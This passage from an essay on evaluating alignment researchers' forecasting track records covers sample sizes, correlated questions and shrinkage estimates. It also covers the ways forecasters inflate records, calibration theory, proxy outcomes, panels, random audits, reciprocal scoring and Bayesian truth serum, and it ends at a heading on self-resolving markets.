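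Peers are busy, and some specialities have only a few, but a language model can forecast every question on the day the researcher records her own forecasts. Language models are also no longer easy to beat on general questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several AI systems have accuracy statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, although the comparison extrapolates from human forecasts made in 2024. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026.

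Those contests mostly cover public events, and predicting these is a different kind of problem from predicting the result of next month's probe experiment. Funders also often need answers to conditional questions, such as what will happen if a government adopts a policy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that nobody has yet shown that the AI systems' success carries over to such questions.

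The model is still a useful comparison because it was trained on so much of the published literature. A researcher who claims to see something she can't put into words ought to beat a forecaster that has only published text to go on. The funder has to save the model's forecast when the researcher makes hers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that when someone runs a model on old questions, search tools leak later information even with a date limit. The funder should also record the model's version, since the researcher's lead could shrink over the years simply because the models improved.

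The most useful comparison is with whatever the funder would rely on without the researcher. For a small foundation that may be the base rate, and for one with a panel of advisers it is the panel's average. A funder who can get forecasts from a good language model for a few pence per question has little reason to pay for judgment that can't beat them.

### How many independent questions

The next problem is telling a real lead from luck. Suppose a calibrated researcher says 70% on every question, so 70% of the events happen. A rival says 50% on every question. Her expected score is 0.21 and the rival scores 0.25, so her average lead is 0.04 per question.

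On any single question the lead is much larger than that in one direction or the other. When the event happens she scores 0.09 and leads by 0.16. When it doesn't, she scores 0.49 and trails by 0.24. The standard deviation of the lead is 0.40 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.18, more than four times the average. Over *n* independent questions the standard error of her average lead is 0.183/√*n*. For the expected lead to be two standard errors above zero,

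*n* = (2 × 0.183 ÷ 0.04)² ≈ 84.

Even with 84 questions, her lead would fall short of two standard errors about half the time, because luck is as likely to reduce it as to increase it. She needs about 130 questions for an 80% chance of passing a one-sided test at the 5% level.

These numbers assume a weak rival. When the researcher's probability is right and the rival's is wrong by *d*, the two-standard-error calculation gives 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*² questions. Against a rival who says 60% instead of 50%, *d* falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and the requirement rises from 84 questions to 336. MacKay similarly finds that, for events with a true probability of 50%, a forecaster who is always 10 percentage points off has a 16% chance of beating a perfect forecaster over 100 questions and a 2% chance over 400.

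Luck matters even more when a funder picks the best of many applicants. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments of 100 questions with 300 contestants whose typical errors ranged from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best never won. The most accurate contestants all made nearly the same forecasts and so got nearly the same score, while a few of the many weaker contestants had errors that happened to move their forecasts toward the actual outcomes. The result depends on the assumptions. When even the best contestants made sizeable errors, the better ones won more often, and Aldous admits that real people's errors are not independent. The result is still a good reason not to fund whoever scores highest after 100 questions.

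### Questions from the same project

Research questions are seldom separate pieces of evidence, although we have counted them that way so far. If the probe from the earlier example fails on the larger model, the researcher will probably also lose on the questions about false alarms, writing style and the conference. For this reason, *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends questions that are as uncorrelated as possible.

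The standard correction multiplies the required number of questions by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of questions per project and *r* is the correlation between leads within a project. With ten questions per project and a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 3.7, so she would need about 311 questions instead of 84, from 31 projects. The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and she would need 16 projects if it were 0.1 or 46 if it were 0.5.

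Asking more about each project helps less and less. With a correlation of 0.3, the figures are as follows.

| Questions per project | Worth this many independent questions | Projects needed to equal 84 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 84 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 45 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 31 |
| 30 | 3.1 | 27 |
| No limit | 3.3 | 25 |

Projects can also depend on each other. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in 2023 who thinks each candidate has an even chance of winning the coming US presidential election, picks one, and answers every question about 2025 as though that candidate had won. This gives a superb score half the time. A researcher who bases ten years of projects on one theory of how models represent deception is in much the same position, even if she does it sincerely, because the results of her 31 projects may all depend on whether that theory is right.

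At three projects a year, which is in line with Olah's estimate of how often researchers get feedback on their choice of problems, a researcher would need just over ten years to complete 31 projects. That would only show that she beats someone who says 50%. She would need about 48 projects, or sixteen years, for an 80% chance of passing the test. Against the rival who says 60%, she would need about 124 projects, or four decades.

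However, a funder does not have to wait for two standard errors. If she says 70% on each of thirty independent questions, she leads the 50% rival when at least 19 of the events happen. A calibrated researcher manages this about 84% of the time. A researcher whose 70% events happen only 60% of the time has no true advantage over the rival, but would still finish ahead 43% of the time. So a lead after thirty questions is about twice as likely from the calibrated researcher as from the other one. This evidence is useful to a funder who also reads her written case, but it is far too weak to replace that case.

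### Getting more from a short record

The easiest improvement is to ask many small questions spread over many projects. One question on each of 84 projects is as informative as 311 questions spread over 31 projects. Few researchers run 84 projects, but they can forecast other people's. A researcher who predicts two outside experiments a week will make more than 84 forecasts within a year. However, such questions mostly test tactical taste.

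He can also pool the forecasts of a team. Ten researchers who each finish three separate projects a year reach 31 in little more than a year. He can then see whether the group beats the rival, which may be all he needs if he funds the group, but he still won't know whose judgment to trust when its members disagree.

For individuals, the remedy is to shrink each person's lead towards the group average, by more when the record is short. The estimate is

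group average + *w* × (own lead − group average),

where the weight *w* is the variance of true skill between researchers divided by the sum of that variance and the variance due to luck.

Suppose a group's average lead over the base rate is 0.02, and its researchers' true leads have a standard deviation of 0.02. The alignment researcher has a measured lead of 0.06 over the equivalent of 40 independent questions, which is about 15 projects at ten questions each. A colleague has a measured lead of 0.07 over the equivalent of 10. With a standard deviation of 0.18 per question, the variance due to luck is 0.18²/40 = 0.00081 for her and 0.18²/10 = 0.00324 for the colleague. The variance of the true leads is 0.02² = 0.0004.

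| | Independent questions | Raw lead | Weight | Estimated lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researcher | 40 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.033 |
| Colleague | 10 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.025 |

The colleague has the better raw record, but the funder should expect the alignment researcher to forecast better from now on. He should also expect about half the lead that her record shows.

The spread of true skill is the least certain number here. A funder with many records can estimate it by checking how much more the leads vary than they would by luck alone. With only five or six records, he would have to take a figure from studies of how stable people's accuracy is. If the true spread were 0.01 instead of 0.02, her weight would fall to 0.11 and her estimated lead to about 0.024, hardly above the group's average.

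## Selective choice of questions and other ways to inflate a record

Shrinking a lead corrects for luck, but not for a researcher who makes her record look better than her judgment. The simplest way to inflate a record is to choose easy questions. Suppose Anna and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, but Anna forecasts only events she is 95% sure of, such as whether a routine training run will finish without crashing, while Ben forecasts experiments he puts at 65%. Anna expects a Brier score of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 and Ben expects 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275, so Anna's score looks almost five times as good.

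Comparing Anna and Ben with a rival forecast reverses their ranking. Anyone who knows how rarely such runs crash can also say 95%, so the rival forecast matches Anna's score of 0.0475 on her questions, and her skill score is zero. On Ben's questions, the rival forecast can do no better than 50%, which scores 0.25, so Ben has a small positive skill score of 1 − 0.2275/0.25 = 0.09.

### How people inflate a record

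Skipping hard questions inflates a record in the same way as picking easy ones, and Anna could do it without meaning to cheat. Sempere and Lawsen show that someone with an average Brier score of 0.09 should, to protect that average, skip every question whose true probability lies between 10% and 90%, even if she knows that probability exactly. Any forecast between 30% and 70% will worsen her average whatever happens, because even the better outcome scores more than 0.3² = 0.09. She would therefore avoid most of the questions on which researchers disagree. To catch this, the funder needs a list of the questions Anna could have answered. If her peers' forecasts are near 50% on the ones she skipped and near 0% or 100% on the ones she answered, she has been selecting.

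A researcher can also improve her score by asking many questions about one result she already expects. Suppose she has ten real forecasts at 65% and knows from a pilot run that her probe does well on the small model. She writes thirty questions about that probe, changing the threshold or the test set slightly each time, and answers 99% to all of them. Her expected average Brier score improves from 0.2275 to about 0.064. Comparing her with peers who haven't seen the pilot run won't remove the benefit, because she gains the same advantage over them on all thirty questions. The signs of this are a batch of questions that all resolve the same way and a lead that mostly disappears when the funder gives each project equal weight.

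A researcher can also improve her score by waiting to make her forecasts. Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020), in *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*, point out that an ordinary Brier score takes no account of when someone made a forecast. Yet predicting a company's annual sales to within 1% is much harder a year ahead than five days before the figures come out. In machine learning, a researcher who waits until a training run is nearly finished can often read the result off the curve. Her forecasts will have late dates, and most of her lead will disappear when the funder compares them with forecasts her peers made on the same day.

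There is a less obvious problem with timing when a question can be settled early in only one direction. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses the example of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. A landing would settle the question at once, but nobody can settle it as "no" until the deadline. Suppose a developer has a 30% chance of adopting the researcher's method halfway through the year, and no chance after that. If the funder averages her Brier score only over the time the question is open, her first-half forecast *q* gets full weight after a "yes" and half weight after a "no". Her second-half forecast can safely be zero, so she expects

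0.3(1 − *q*)² + 0.7 × ½*q*²,

which is lowest at *q* = 46%, well above her honest 30%. The cure is to fix the weight of every day in advance. Metaculus does this by counting the days between an early answer and the scheduled closing date, with a score of zero.

Vague wording lets a researcher improve her record after the outcomes are known. If she has said 70% on twenty questions and can get two failures counted as successes, each of those two scores improves from 0.49 to 0.09, and her average improves by 0.04. A forecaster who says 70% and is right 70% of the time has the same expected lead, 0.04, over someone who always says 50%. The funder should check who settled the doubtful cases and how often they were decided in her favor.

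A forecaster can inflate her record even more by keeping her forecasts private and publishing only the successes. If she gives an 80% chance of heads on every coin flip, her expected Brier score is a poor 0.34, but if she publishes only the forecasts that came true, her visible score is 0.04. Date stamps don't prevent this, because she can stamp forecasts of both 80% and 20% for the same event and later reveal the better one. Numbering the forecasts helps, because readers can tell from missing numbers that she left some out. Even when nobody cheats, a funder can see a flattering selection of records if only people with lucky ones apply.

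Finally, a contest with one prize gives people a reason to exaggerate. Imagine 21 researchers who all correctly believe that each of ten independent experiments has a 70% chance of success. If everyone is honest, they tie and each has about a 5% chance of the prize. If one of them instead forecasts 100% for every experiment, she beats the others whenever at most one experiment fails, which happens 15% of the time. This triples her chance of winning but worsens her expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.30. Her forecasts will look good in a contest she wins, even though they will be too extreme over a long record.

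*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, 2021) describes this incentive and proposes two contests that avoid it. In the first, forecasters do best by reporting what they actually believe, and the most accurate forecaster is the most likely to win but can still lose. The second almost certainly picks the best forecaster once there are enough events, provided that learning about one event wouldn't change anyone's forecast of another. Research questions from the same project usually don't meet that condition. A funder who gives a single grant to the top scorer is running a forecasting contest, whether or not they mean to.

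### Why good calibration proves little

A researcher can fake calibration more easily than a good Brier score by stating the base rate every time, so calibration is not a safer check for a funder worried about these tactics. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives the example of a place where it rains every other day. A forecaster who says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one is perfectly calibrated. A forecaster who says 50% every day is also perfectly calibrated in the long run, but that forecast is useless for deciding when to take an umbrella. The first forecaster's Brier score is 0 and the second's is 0.25.

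A researcher can also make poor calibration look good by adding easy questions. If only five of her ten 70% forecasts came true, she can assign 70% to seven more events that are nearly certain to happen. Once they happen, 12 of her 17 forecasts (71%) have come true, so she looks calibrated. Her Brier score is worse than if she had given those seven events honest probabilities, because each adds a squared error of 0.09 instead of almost nothing.

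In 1998 the economists Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra published a much stronger result, that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can guarantee that her forecasts will be calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) explains that she has to choose her forecasts partly at random. If she followed a fixed rule, an opponent who knew the rule could make it rain whenever she said less than 50% and keep it dry otherwise, and she would always be wrong by at least 50 percentage points. When she draws her forecast at random, the opponent has to choose the weather without knowing her forecast.

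*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) gives a short proof that treats this as a game between the forecaster and a "rainmaker". First suppose that the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy, including the odds of any dice he rolls. She can then work out the chance of rain each day, round it to the nearest 10% and announce it. On days when she says 70%, the true chance is between 65% and 75%, so over enough days the frequency of rain will be close to 70%. She therefore has a way to stay close to calibrated against any strategy she knows the rainmaker is using.

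The surprising step uses John von Neumann's minimax theorem. In a game with finitely many moves, where both players may randomise, if one player has a good reply to each of the other's strategies, then that player also has a single strategy that does well against all of them. The forecaster can use that strategy without knowing anything about the rainmaker. Hart mentions that several journals rejected the original paper because they thought the result could not be true.

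The guarantee is useful only after many forecasts. Hart's proof gives an average calibration error of at most 1/*N* after *N*³ forecasts, so guaranteeing an error of at most 10 percentage points takes 1,000 forecasts, and 5 points takes 8,000. A researcher with 84 forecasts would do better to state base rates. Still, the theorem shows that someone who knows nothing about the subject can pass a calibration test.

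Theorists then asked whether a better test could identify the ignorant forecaster. Olszewski (2015), in *Calibration and Expert Testing*, surveys results showing that someone who knows only how a test works can pass many of the tests that a forecaster with the true probabilities would pass. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, construct one of the exceptions. Testing two forecasters on the same events also helps, because the funder can take the cases where one said 70% and the other said 40% and see which was closer to the observed frequency.

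Foster and Hart recommend the Brier score because an ignorant forecaster can reduce her calibration error to zero but can't distinguish the experiments that will succeed from those that will fail. They also show that a funder can correct a researcher's calibration before her record is complete. Each time she says 70%, for example, he can substitute the fraction of her earlier 70% predictions that came true. In the long run, this improves her Brier score by at least her calibration error, whatever the outcomes are.

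### Remedies and what they cost

If everyone has to answer the same questions, nobody can gain by choosing which to answer. But researchers in different specialities may have few questions in common that any of them knows much about, and the mix of questions still affects who scores best. Paleka and colleagues consider a set in which half the questions are coin tosses and half concern rare events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses scores 0.125, where lower is better. One who knows nothing about the rare events beyond their base rate, but lowers the coin-toss score from 0.25 to 0.15, scores about 0.10 and appears better. A funder who hopes to back unlikely breakthroughs would probably prefer the first forecaster, and so should report scores for the two kinds of question separately.

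Having someone else write the questions prevents splitting and most vague wording. If the questions concern other teams' experiments, the researcher also can't steer the work towards her forecast. But the writer must know the field, which makes this one of the more demanding remedies. The writer may also have an interest in the result. A commenter in the discussion *Superforecasters learning to choose easier questions* notes that a forecasting firm could build a reputation by learning to write questions that look harder than they are.

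Comparing a researcher with her peers on the same question at the same time adjusts for both easy questions and late forecasts. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) subtracts the average score on each question and divides by the standard deviation. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) does this separately for each question on each day. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* takes its crowd median from the previous 11 forecasts, all by different people. A small area of alignment research may not have 11 people to ask.

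Under peer comparison, if the funder averages a researcher's leads, she can raise her score by skipping questions on which her peers are already nearly right. When they give an event a 5% chance and she knows it won't happen, she gains only 0.0025, which would lower an average lead of 0.02. Adding up the leads removes this incentive, but she can then raise her total by copying the peers' average on every question she knows nothing about. Sempere and Lawsen wrote in 2021 that one of them, a top-50 forecaster on Metaculus, thought someone could reach the top 100 within a few months by copying the crowd.

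Forecasters can also improve their relative standing by making other people's forecasts worse. Sempere and Lawsen describe a forecaster who uses puppet accounts to submit bad forecasts so that she looks good by comparison. Researchers are more likely to withhold a pilot result that would help their colleagues. In a field that depends on sharing early results, that could do more damage than a few inflated records, which is a good reason to seal forecasts and keep rewards modest.

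Statistical models of question difficulty allow comparisons between people who answered different questions. Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *An IRT forecasting model*, adapt item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of the questions together. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI forecasters, uses a simpler method that subtracts a question's estimated difficulty from the Brier score and adds back the average difficulty, according to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026). For questions taken from prediction markets, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price.

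The adjustment seems to help a great deal. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports the institute's own simulations, in which rankings by adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the forecasters' true ranking, compared with 0.64 for rankings by plain Brier score. But Dominus also found a weakness when examining real data. For each additional point in the market's Brier score on a question, the average forecaster's score rose by only about two-thirds of a point. Entrants therefore did better relative to the market on questions where the market was unsure, and anyone free to choose questions could improve their adjusted score by picking those. Most research fields have neither a market price nor enough shared forecasts to fit such a model, so the adjustment is mainly useful on large platforms.

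Publicly timestamping forecasts is easy and prevents backdating, but it lets competing teams see what a researcher is planning. She can avoid this by depositing sealed, numbered forecasts with the funder and opening them when the results come in.

### Scoring the questions nobody answered

The remaining remedy is to score each researcher on every question, which requires a rule for scoring the ones she skipped or answered late. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Good Judgment Open have chosen quite different rules, and researchers have proposed others.

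| Scheme | Question never answered | Time before the first forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus tournaments since March 2024 | Zero, the same as an average peer | Zero |
| Good Judgment Open, as of 2020 | Zero, the same as a typical forecaster | Zero, so a late forecaster's lead shrinks |
| ForecastBench | Counts as a forecast of 50%, and a model must answer at least 95% of questions | Does not arise, because all forecasts have a due date |
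| Schuler and colleagues' proposal | The worst possible score | The worst possible score |

Metaculus adds up each forecaster's Peer scores, which measure how much better her logarithmic score was than everyone else's on the same question. It gives lower weight to questions that are highly correlated with others. Prizes are proportional to the square of the total, so someone who answers all forty questions gets four times as much as someone who answers twenty with the same lead per question. Metaculus says that this is "essentially proper" if there are enough independent questions. To discourage copying, it hides the crowd's forecast for a period after many tournament questions open.

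If missing forecasts score zero, a bad forecast made early does worse than the same forecast made late because it counts for more days, so a researcher who is unsure of her judgment has a reason to wait. Schuler and colleagues found this problem in Good Judgment Open's rule. They propose giving the worst possible score for every missing day and weighting errors more heavily as the answer approaches. This removes the reason to wait, but it would be harsh on a researcher who went on leave.

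ForecastBench now publishes its results as a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − the square root of the average Brier score), adjusted for difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* at first described the index as strictly proper, but withdrew the claim in March 2026. For a single question, the square root of the Brier score is just the distance between forecast and outcome, which is not a proper score. The problem is minor over hundreds of questions, but a funder scoring short records should use the Brier score.

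For research, Metaculus's "spot" score may be the most useful model. It counts only the forecast in place at a fixed time, usually when the crowd's forecast becomes visible. Each quarter, a funder could have an adviser list the experiments that teams in the field have announced, draw twenty at random, and ask everyone for sealed forecasts by the same date. Researchers would then have no reason to follow the news every day or to wait for more information.

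The funder would also learn something about the researchers' ability from how many questions they answered. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017), in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, found that good forecasters tend to choose to answer more questions than bad forecasters do, and that a model could estimate ability better by using this number along with the forecasts than by using the forecasts alone. But once the funder rewards researchers for answering more questions, he will learn less from the number they answer.

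Coverage requirements should still allow for specialists. Suppose the alignment researcher answers only the ten questions about deception probes out of a hundred on the wider field, and leads her peers by 0.10 on each. If the funder counts her lead as zero on the other ninety, her average lead is only 0.01. That is the right figure if he wants her advice on the whole field, but 0.10 is the right figure if he only wants to know whether to trust her about deception probes, provided that she named the speciality before anyone wrote the questions and then answered every question in it. If she names it after the results are in, the 0.10 means very little, since almost anyone who answers a hundred questions can find ten that went well.

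## Settling forecasts of research value when the outcome comes late or never

A researcher can answer every question in her speciality before the funder knows whether her work made AI safer. In the earlier set of eight questions, a panel was to judge this in 2031. Even 2031 is too soon for some research, because the value of a mathematical result may depend on what people build with it thirty years later.

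Waiting doesn't help if the answer depends on a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the project. If another team would have found the same method six months later, the project saved only six months, but nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Comparing cases with and without an intervention can also mislead. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic. Governments are most likely to impose a mandate when deaths are high, so a forecaster who is sure that masks save lives may still predict more deaths if there is a mandate. Similarly, funders may spend the most on an alignment problem when they are most worried about it.

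Work to prevent a catastrophe is even harder to evaluate, because success leaves nothing to observe. Suppose a project cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 9%. The chance of no catastrophe is then 91% with the project and 90% without it, so the absence of a catastrophe gives the funder almost no evidence that the project worked.

In all these cases the funder has to score forecasts against something other than the outcome he cares about.

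### Proxy outcomes

The usual substitute for research value is a proxy outcome that can be observed soon, such as citations or adoption. The funder names the proxy, a threshold and a date in advance, then scores the forecasts as usual. Question 6 in the earlier set, on whether an AI developer would use the deception probe before releasing a model, was a proxy for reduced risk.

Citations are the most common proxy for the value of academic work. Sgroi and Oswald (2012), in *How Should Peer-Review Panels Behave?*, assume that reviewers can observe a paper's importance only imperfectly at first and that citations gradually reveal it. They use Bayesian updating to suggest how much weight reviewers should give to citations and how much to the paper itself. On this reasoning, citations should count for little when a paper is new and for more as it ages, so a funder who uses them to settle a forecast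 after one year is relying on them when they are least informative.

A researcher can predict a proxy perfectly without being able to pick valuable projects. Suppose 20 of 100 projects are valuable, and within three years 12 of those 20 and 16 of the other 80 pass fifty citations. A researcher who correctly predicts, with full confidence, which projects will pass gets a perfect Brier score of zero. But if a funder backs the 28 projects she expects to pass, only 12 of them (43%) are valuable, and the funder misses the other 8 valuable projects.

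These errors are unlikely to be random. A paper in a crowded area gets citations because many people work there, while a paper on a neglected problem may have hardly any readers for years. Our alignment researcher wants to work on something almost nobody else is pursuing, so citations would be biased against her even if she were right. Adoption is a better proxy for her, because one developer's use of a method can matter even if few academics have noticed it, but a developer may adopt a probe because it is cheap or reassuring. And once researchers know which proxy counts, they have a reason to choose projects that do well on it.

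### A panel that judges at a fixed date

A funder can instead have a panel judge the research directly. The funder names the judges, the criteria and the date in advance, and researchers forecast the panel's verdict. The panel can consider things that citation counts don't measure, such as whether a result was correct or whether someone else was about to publish it.

The best-documented example uses the UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF), in which panels of academics grade the work of university departments from unclassified up to four stars, or "world-leading". The grades influence how the government distributes about £2 billion a year, according to the University of Bristol's *Report reveals potential of AI to help UK Higher Education sector assess*.

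Munafo, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to forecast research evaluations*, ran a prediction market on the results of 33 chemistry departments in the 2014 national assessment. The market was open for two weeks shortly before the results came out. Sixteen chemists, each with points worth £30, traded contracts that paid out if a department's average grade fell within a given range. They had already given their own estimates in a survey. The results of the previous assessment, in 2008, provide a simple rival forecast.

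| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the 2014 scores | Correlation of the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Market prices | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Average of the traders' survey answers | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Scores from the 2008 assessment | 0.84 | 0.79 |

All three did well, but someone who had looked up the 2008 scores would have done about as well as the traders. The market's errors were smaller than the survey's, partly because its starting prices happened to suit the weaker departments, where few people traded. More than half the departments had four traders or fewer, and two had no trades. The study shows that academics can predict a panel's verdict, but it gives little evidence that they knew anything the previous panel hadn't reported.

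The market was also worse at predicting the grades for impact, the part of the assessment that covers effects outside academia, with a correlation of only 0.50. The traders were betting on the overall score, so this isn't a fair test of what they knew about impact, but a funder who cares about practical effects shouldn't assume that the higher figure applies to impact.

A funder choosing projects needs forecasts about individual pieces of work. Jisc's *Prediction markets pilot* (2022) describes a follow-up in which academics at three universities predicted the ratings of 170 individual research outputs, using six markets with 4 to 31 participants each. But the REF publishes ratings only as totals for each institution and subject, as *Judging a book by its cover* (2023) points out, so outsiders can't look up how the panel rated a particular paper. A funder that sets up its own panel should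 require a separate written verdict on each project.

Panels make two kinds of mistake. Random ones are less serious, because the funder needs a longer record but the better forecaster still wins eventually. Suppose a panel gives the wrong verdict 20% of the time, at random. A researcher who believes a project has a 70% chance of being valuable should then forecast a 62% chance of a favourable verdict. Her expected lead over someone who always forecasts 50% falls from 0.04 to 0.0144, and the number of independent questions she needs to demonstrate that lead (by the two-standard-error calculation used earlier) rises from 84 to about 262.

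A longer forecasting record doesn't correct for a biased panel. Jisc's *Prediction markets FAQs* (2020) acknowledges that even a perfect market would preserve any bias in the REF panels, and that traders who share the bias may predict better. *Judging a book by its cover* mentions long-standing rumours that panels use lists of "four-star journals" to grade articles. If a panel does this, forecasting its verdicts largely means forecasting where people will publish, and the funder gets a proxy for the expert judgment he paid for. He can reduce the problem by hiding authors' names, journals and the forecasts from the judges, and by including some judges from outside the field. The alignment researcher would particularly want outside judges if most specialists already think her direction is a dead end.

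### Random audits

If a careful panel's investigation of one project costs £20,000, investigating a hundred costs £2 million. The funder can save most of this by investigating only a random sample and paying more for forecasts about the sampled projects. *Scaling prediction markets with meta markets* traces the idea to Hanson, who suggested that a prediction market could forecast court verdicts while courts heard only a random sample of cases.

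If the funder settles a fraction *q* of the questions and multiplies each payment by 1/*q*, the forecaster's expected payment stays the same. For a forecast that would have earned *S*, it is

*q* × (*S*/*q*) + (1 − *q*) × 0 = *S*.

With 5% of questions audited, each audited forecast earns twenty times the normal payment. The hundred investigations now cost about £100,000. Researchers who don't know which projects the funder will choose have the same reason to be careful about all of them.

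The payments become much more variable. A forecast that would have earned £10 for certain now earns £200 one time in twenty and nothing otherwise, with a standard deviation of about £44. Over 100 questions, a forecaster still expects £1,000, but the standard deviation is £436. Someone who dislikes risk may not find this worth the effort. The funder also has to ensure that payments are never negative, because few researchers could pay a penalty multiplied by twenty.

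The audited fraction can vary between questions. The court scheme favours uncertain cases, and a funder could audit 20% of disputed projects at five times the payment and 2% of obvious ones at fifty times. Every question must have some chance of an audit, and the draw must happen after everyone has submitted a forecast.

Random audits give a large group of forecasters a good incentive to be honest, but they produce too few scores to show quickly who is best. If 5% of forecasts are audited, a record of 400 contains only 20 scores, and a researcher would have to make about 1,680 forecasts to get 84 scores. Replication Markets faced this trade-off on a large scale, because teams tested few of the claims that people had forecast.

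Audits also work only for questions that somebody could settle now with enough money, such as whether a published result holds up when another team reruns the code. Investigating 5% of projects in 2027 won't reveal what any of them will have done for humanity by 2060.

### Predicting another group's forecasts

The remaining methods need no outcome because they score people against each other. In reciprocal scoring, the funder recruits forecasters with good track records, splits them into two groups that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. Each forecaster has to predict what other careful people will conclude, and the obvious way to do that is to work out the answer carefully. *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the truth as a Schelling point, an answer that people settle on without communicating because each expects the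 others to choose it.

Lazy answers can be a stable outcome, just as careful work can. If everyone expects everyone else to answer "zero", then answering "zero" wins the prize. Karger and colleagues show that one forecaster who always does the work is enough to remove the lazy outcomes in a simple model where people win only by matching exactly. This requires the others to know that such a person is taking part and to expect hard work to lead everyone to the same answer.

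They tested the method in June 2021 on questions that would soon have known answers, so that they could measure accuracy. They asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group competed for prizes based on the Brier score. Another competed to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A control group entered a random prize draw. The table shows each group's median error on a standardised scale, where a more negative number is better.

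| Group | Error of the central forecast | Error across the whole range forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier score | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the main measure, reciprocal scoring worked as well as scoring against the truth, and both beat the control group. On the second measure, it did slightly worse than the Brier score (*p* = 0.03). The experiment somewhat favored reciprocal scoring, though, because the superforecasters on the panel were themselves competing to predict the real outcomes. Their median therefore reflected an incentive to be accurate that they wouldn't have on a question with no answer.

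In a second study, with no such tie, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predicted how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 under thirteen policies or combinations of policies. The rank correlation between the two teams' estimates of lives saved was 0.83. Some of their shared conclusions fit later research, such as the small effect they expected from banning gatherings of more than 50 people. Others, such as their ranking of a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy, fit less well. Several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders, although they often covered looser versions.

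The method's main weakness for choosing alignment research is that it discourages forecasters from reporting what they alone know. Suppose our researcher believes that a direction has a 70% chance of working but expects the other group's median to be 30%. Reporting 70% would put her 40 percentage points from that median, so she does best by reporting 30%. Karger and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the same information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%.

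That reply works for an obscure news article, but a small research area may have only five people on the other team, and the chance that all five miss the information is then 59%. If her knowledge is a feeling built up over ten years of experiments, nobody else can find it by searching harder. Reciprocal scoring gives her a reason to hide the part of her judgment that she was asking the funder to trust.

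The method is more useful for getting an estimate from a group. In their paper on existential risk, Karger and colleagues propose using it to judge how much different measures would reduce a danger. *The forecasting proficiency test* suggests that comparing people's forecasts with each other could also identify capable forecasters before any of the questions settle.

### Bayesian truth serum

A funder who wants to hear unpopular opinions can use a method that rewards people for stating them honestly. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed asking each person for their own answer and for the share of other respondents they expect to give each answer. An answer scores high if it is more common than people predicted. Its score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric mean of its predicted shares. Each person also earns a score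 for predicting the shares accurately.

Suppose the funder asks a large group of alignment researchers whether a neglected direction is promising.

| Answer | Predicted share | Actual share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promising | 20% | 30% | ln(0.30/0.20) = ln(1.5) ≈ 0.41 |
| Not promising | 80% | 70% | ln(0.70/0.80) = ln(0.875) ≈ −0.13 |

The people who called it promising do better, although 70% of the group disagreed with them.

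Honest answers have higher expected scores because people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Suppose a research direction is equally likely to be good or not, and that 40% of specialists get a good impression of it if it is good and 10% do if it isn't. A researcher with a good impression puts the chance that the direction is good at 80%, so she expects 34% of the others to share her impression. A researcher without one expects only 22% of the others to have it. The researcher with the good impression is therefore probably in the minority and knows it, but she expects her answer to be more common than the group predicts. If everyone else is honest and the group is large, her expected score is about 0.17 for answering honestly and −0.12 for giving the majority's answer.

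The calculation depends on everyone starting from the same view of how impressions relate to the truth. Researchers who disagree about what makes a direction promising may not share such a view. The method also needs many respondents, because in a group of ten a single answer moves the actual share by 10 percentage points.

Even if these conditions hold, the method rewards people for saying what they believe, which may be false. According to *Surprising Popularity*, its great advantage over prediction markets is that nobody running it has to learn the truth later, so people can apply it even to moral questions. For the same reason, a high score for "promising" doesn't establish that a research direction is promising. The method gives the funder an honest survey of expert opinions, including ones that specialists might hesitate to express in front of colleagues.

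### Self-resolving markets

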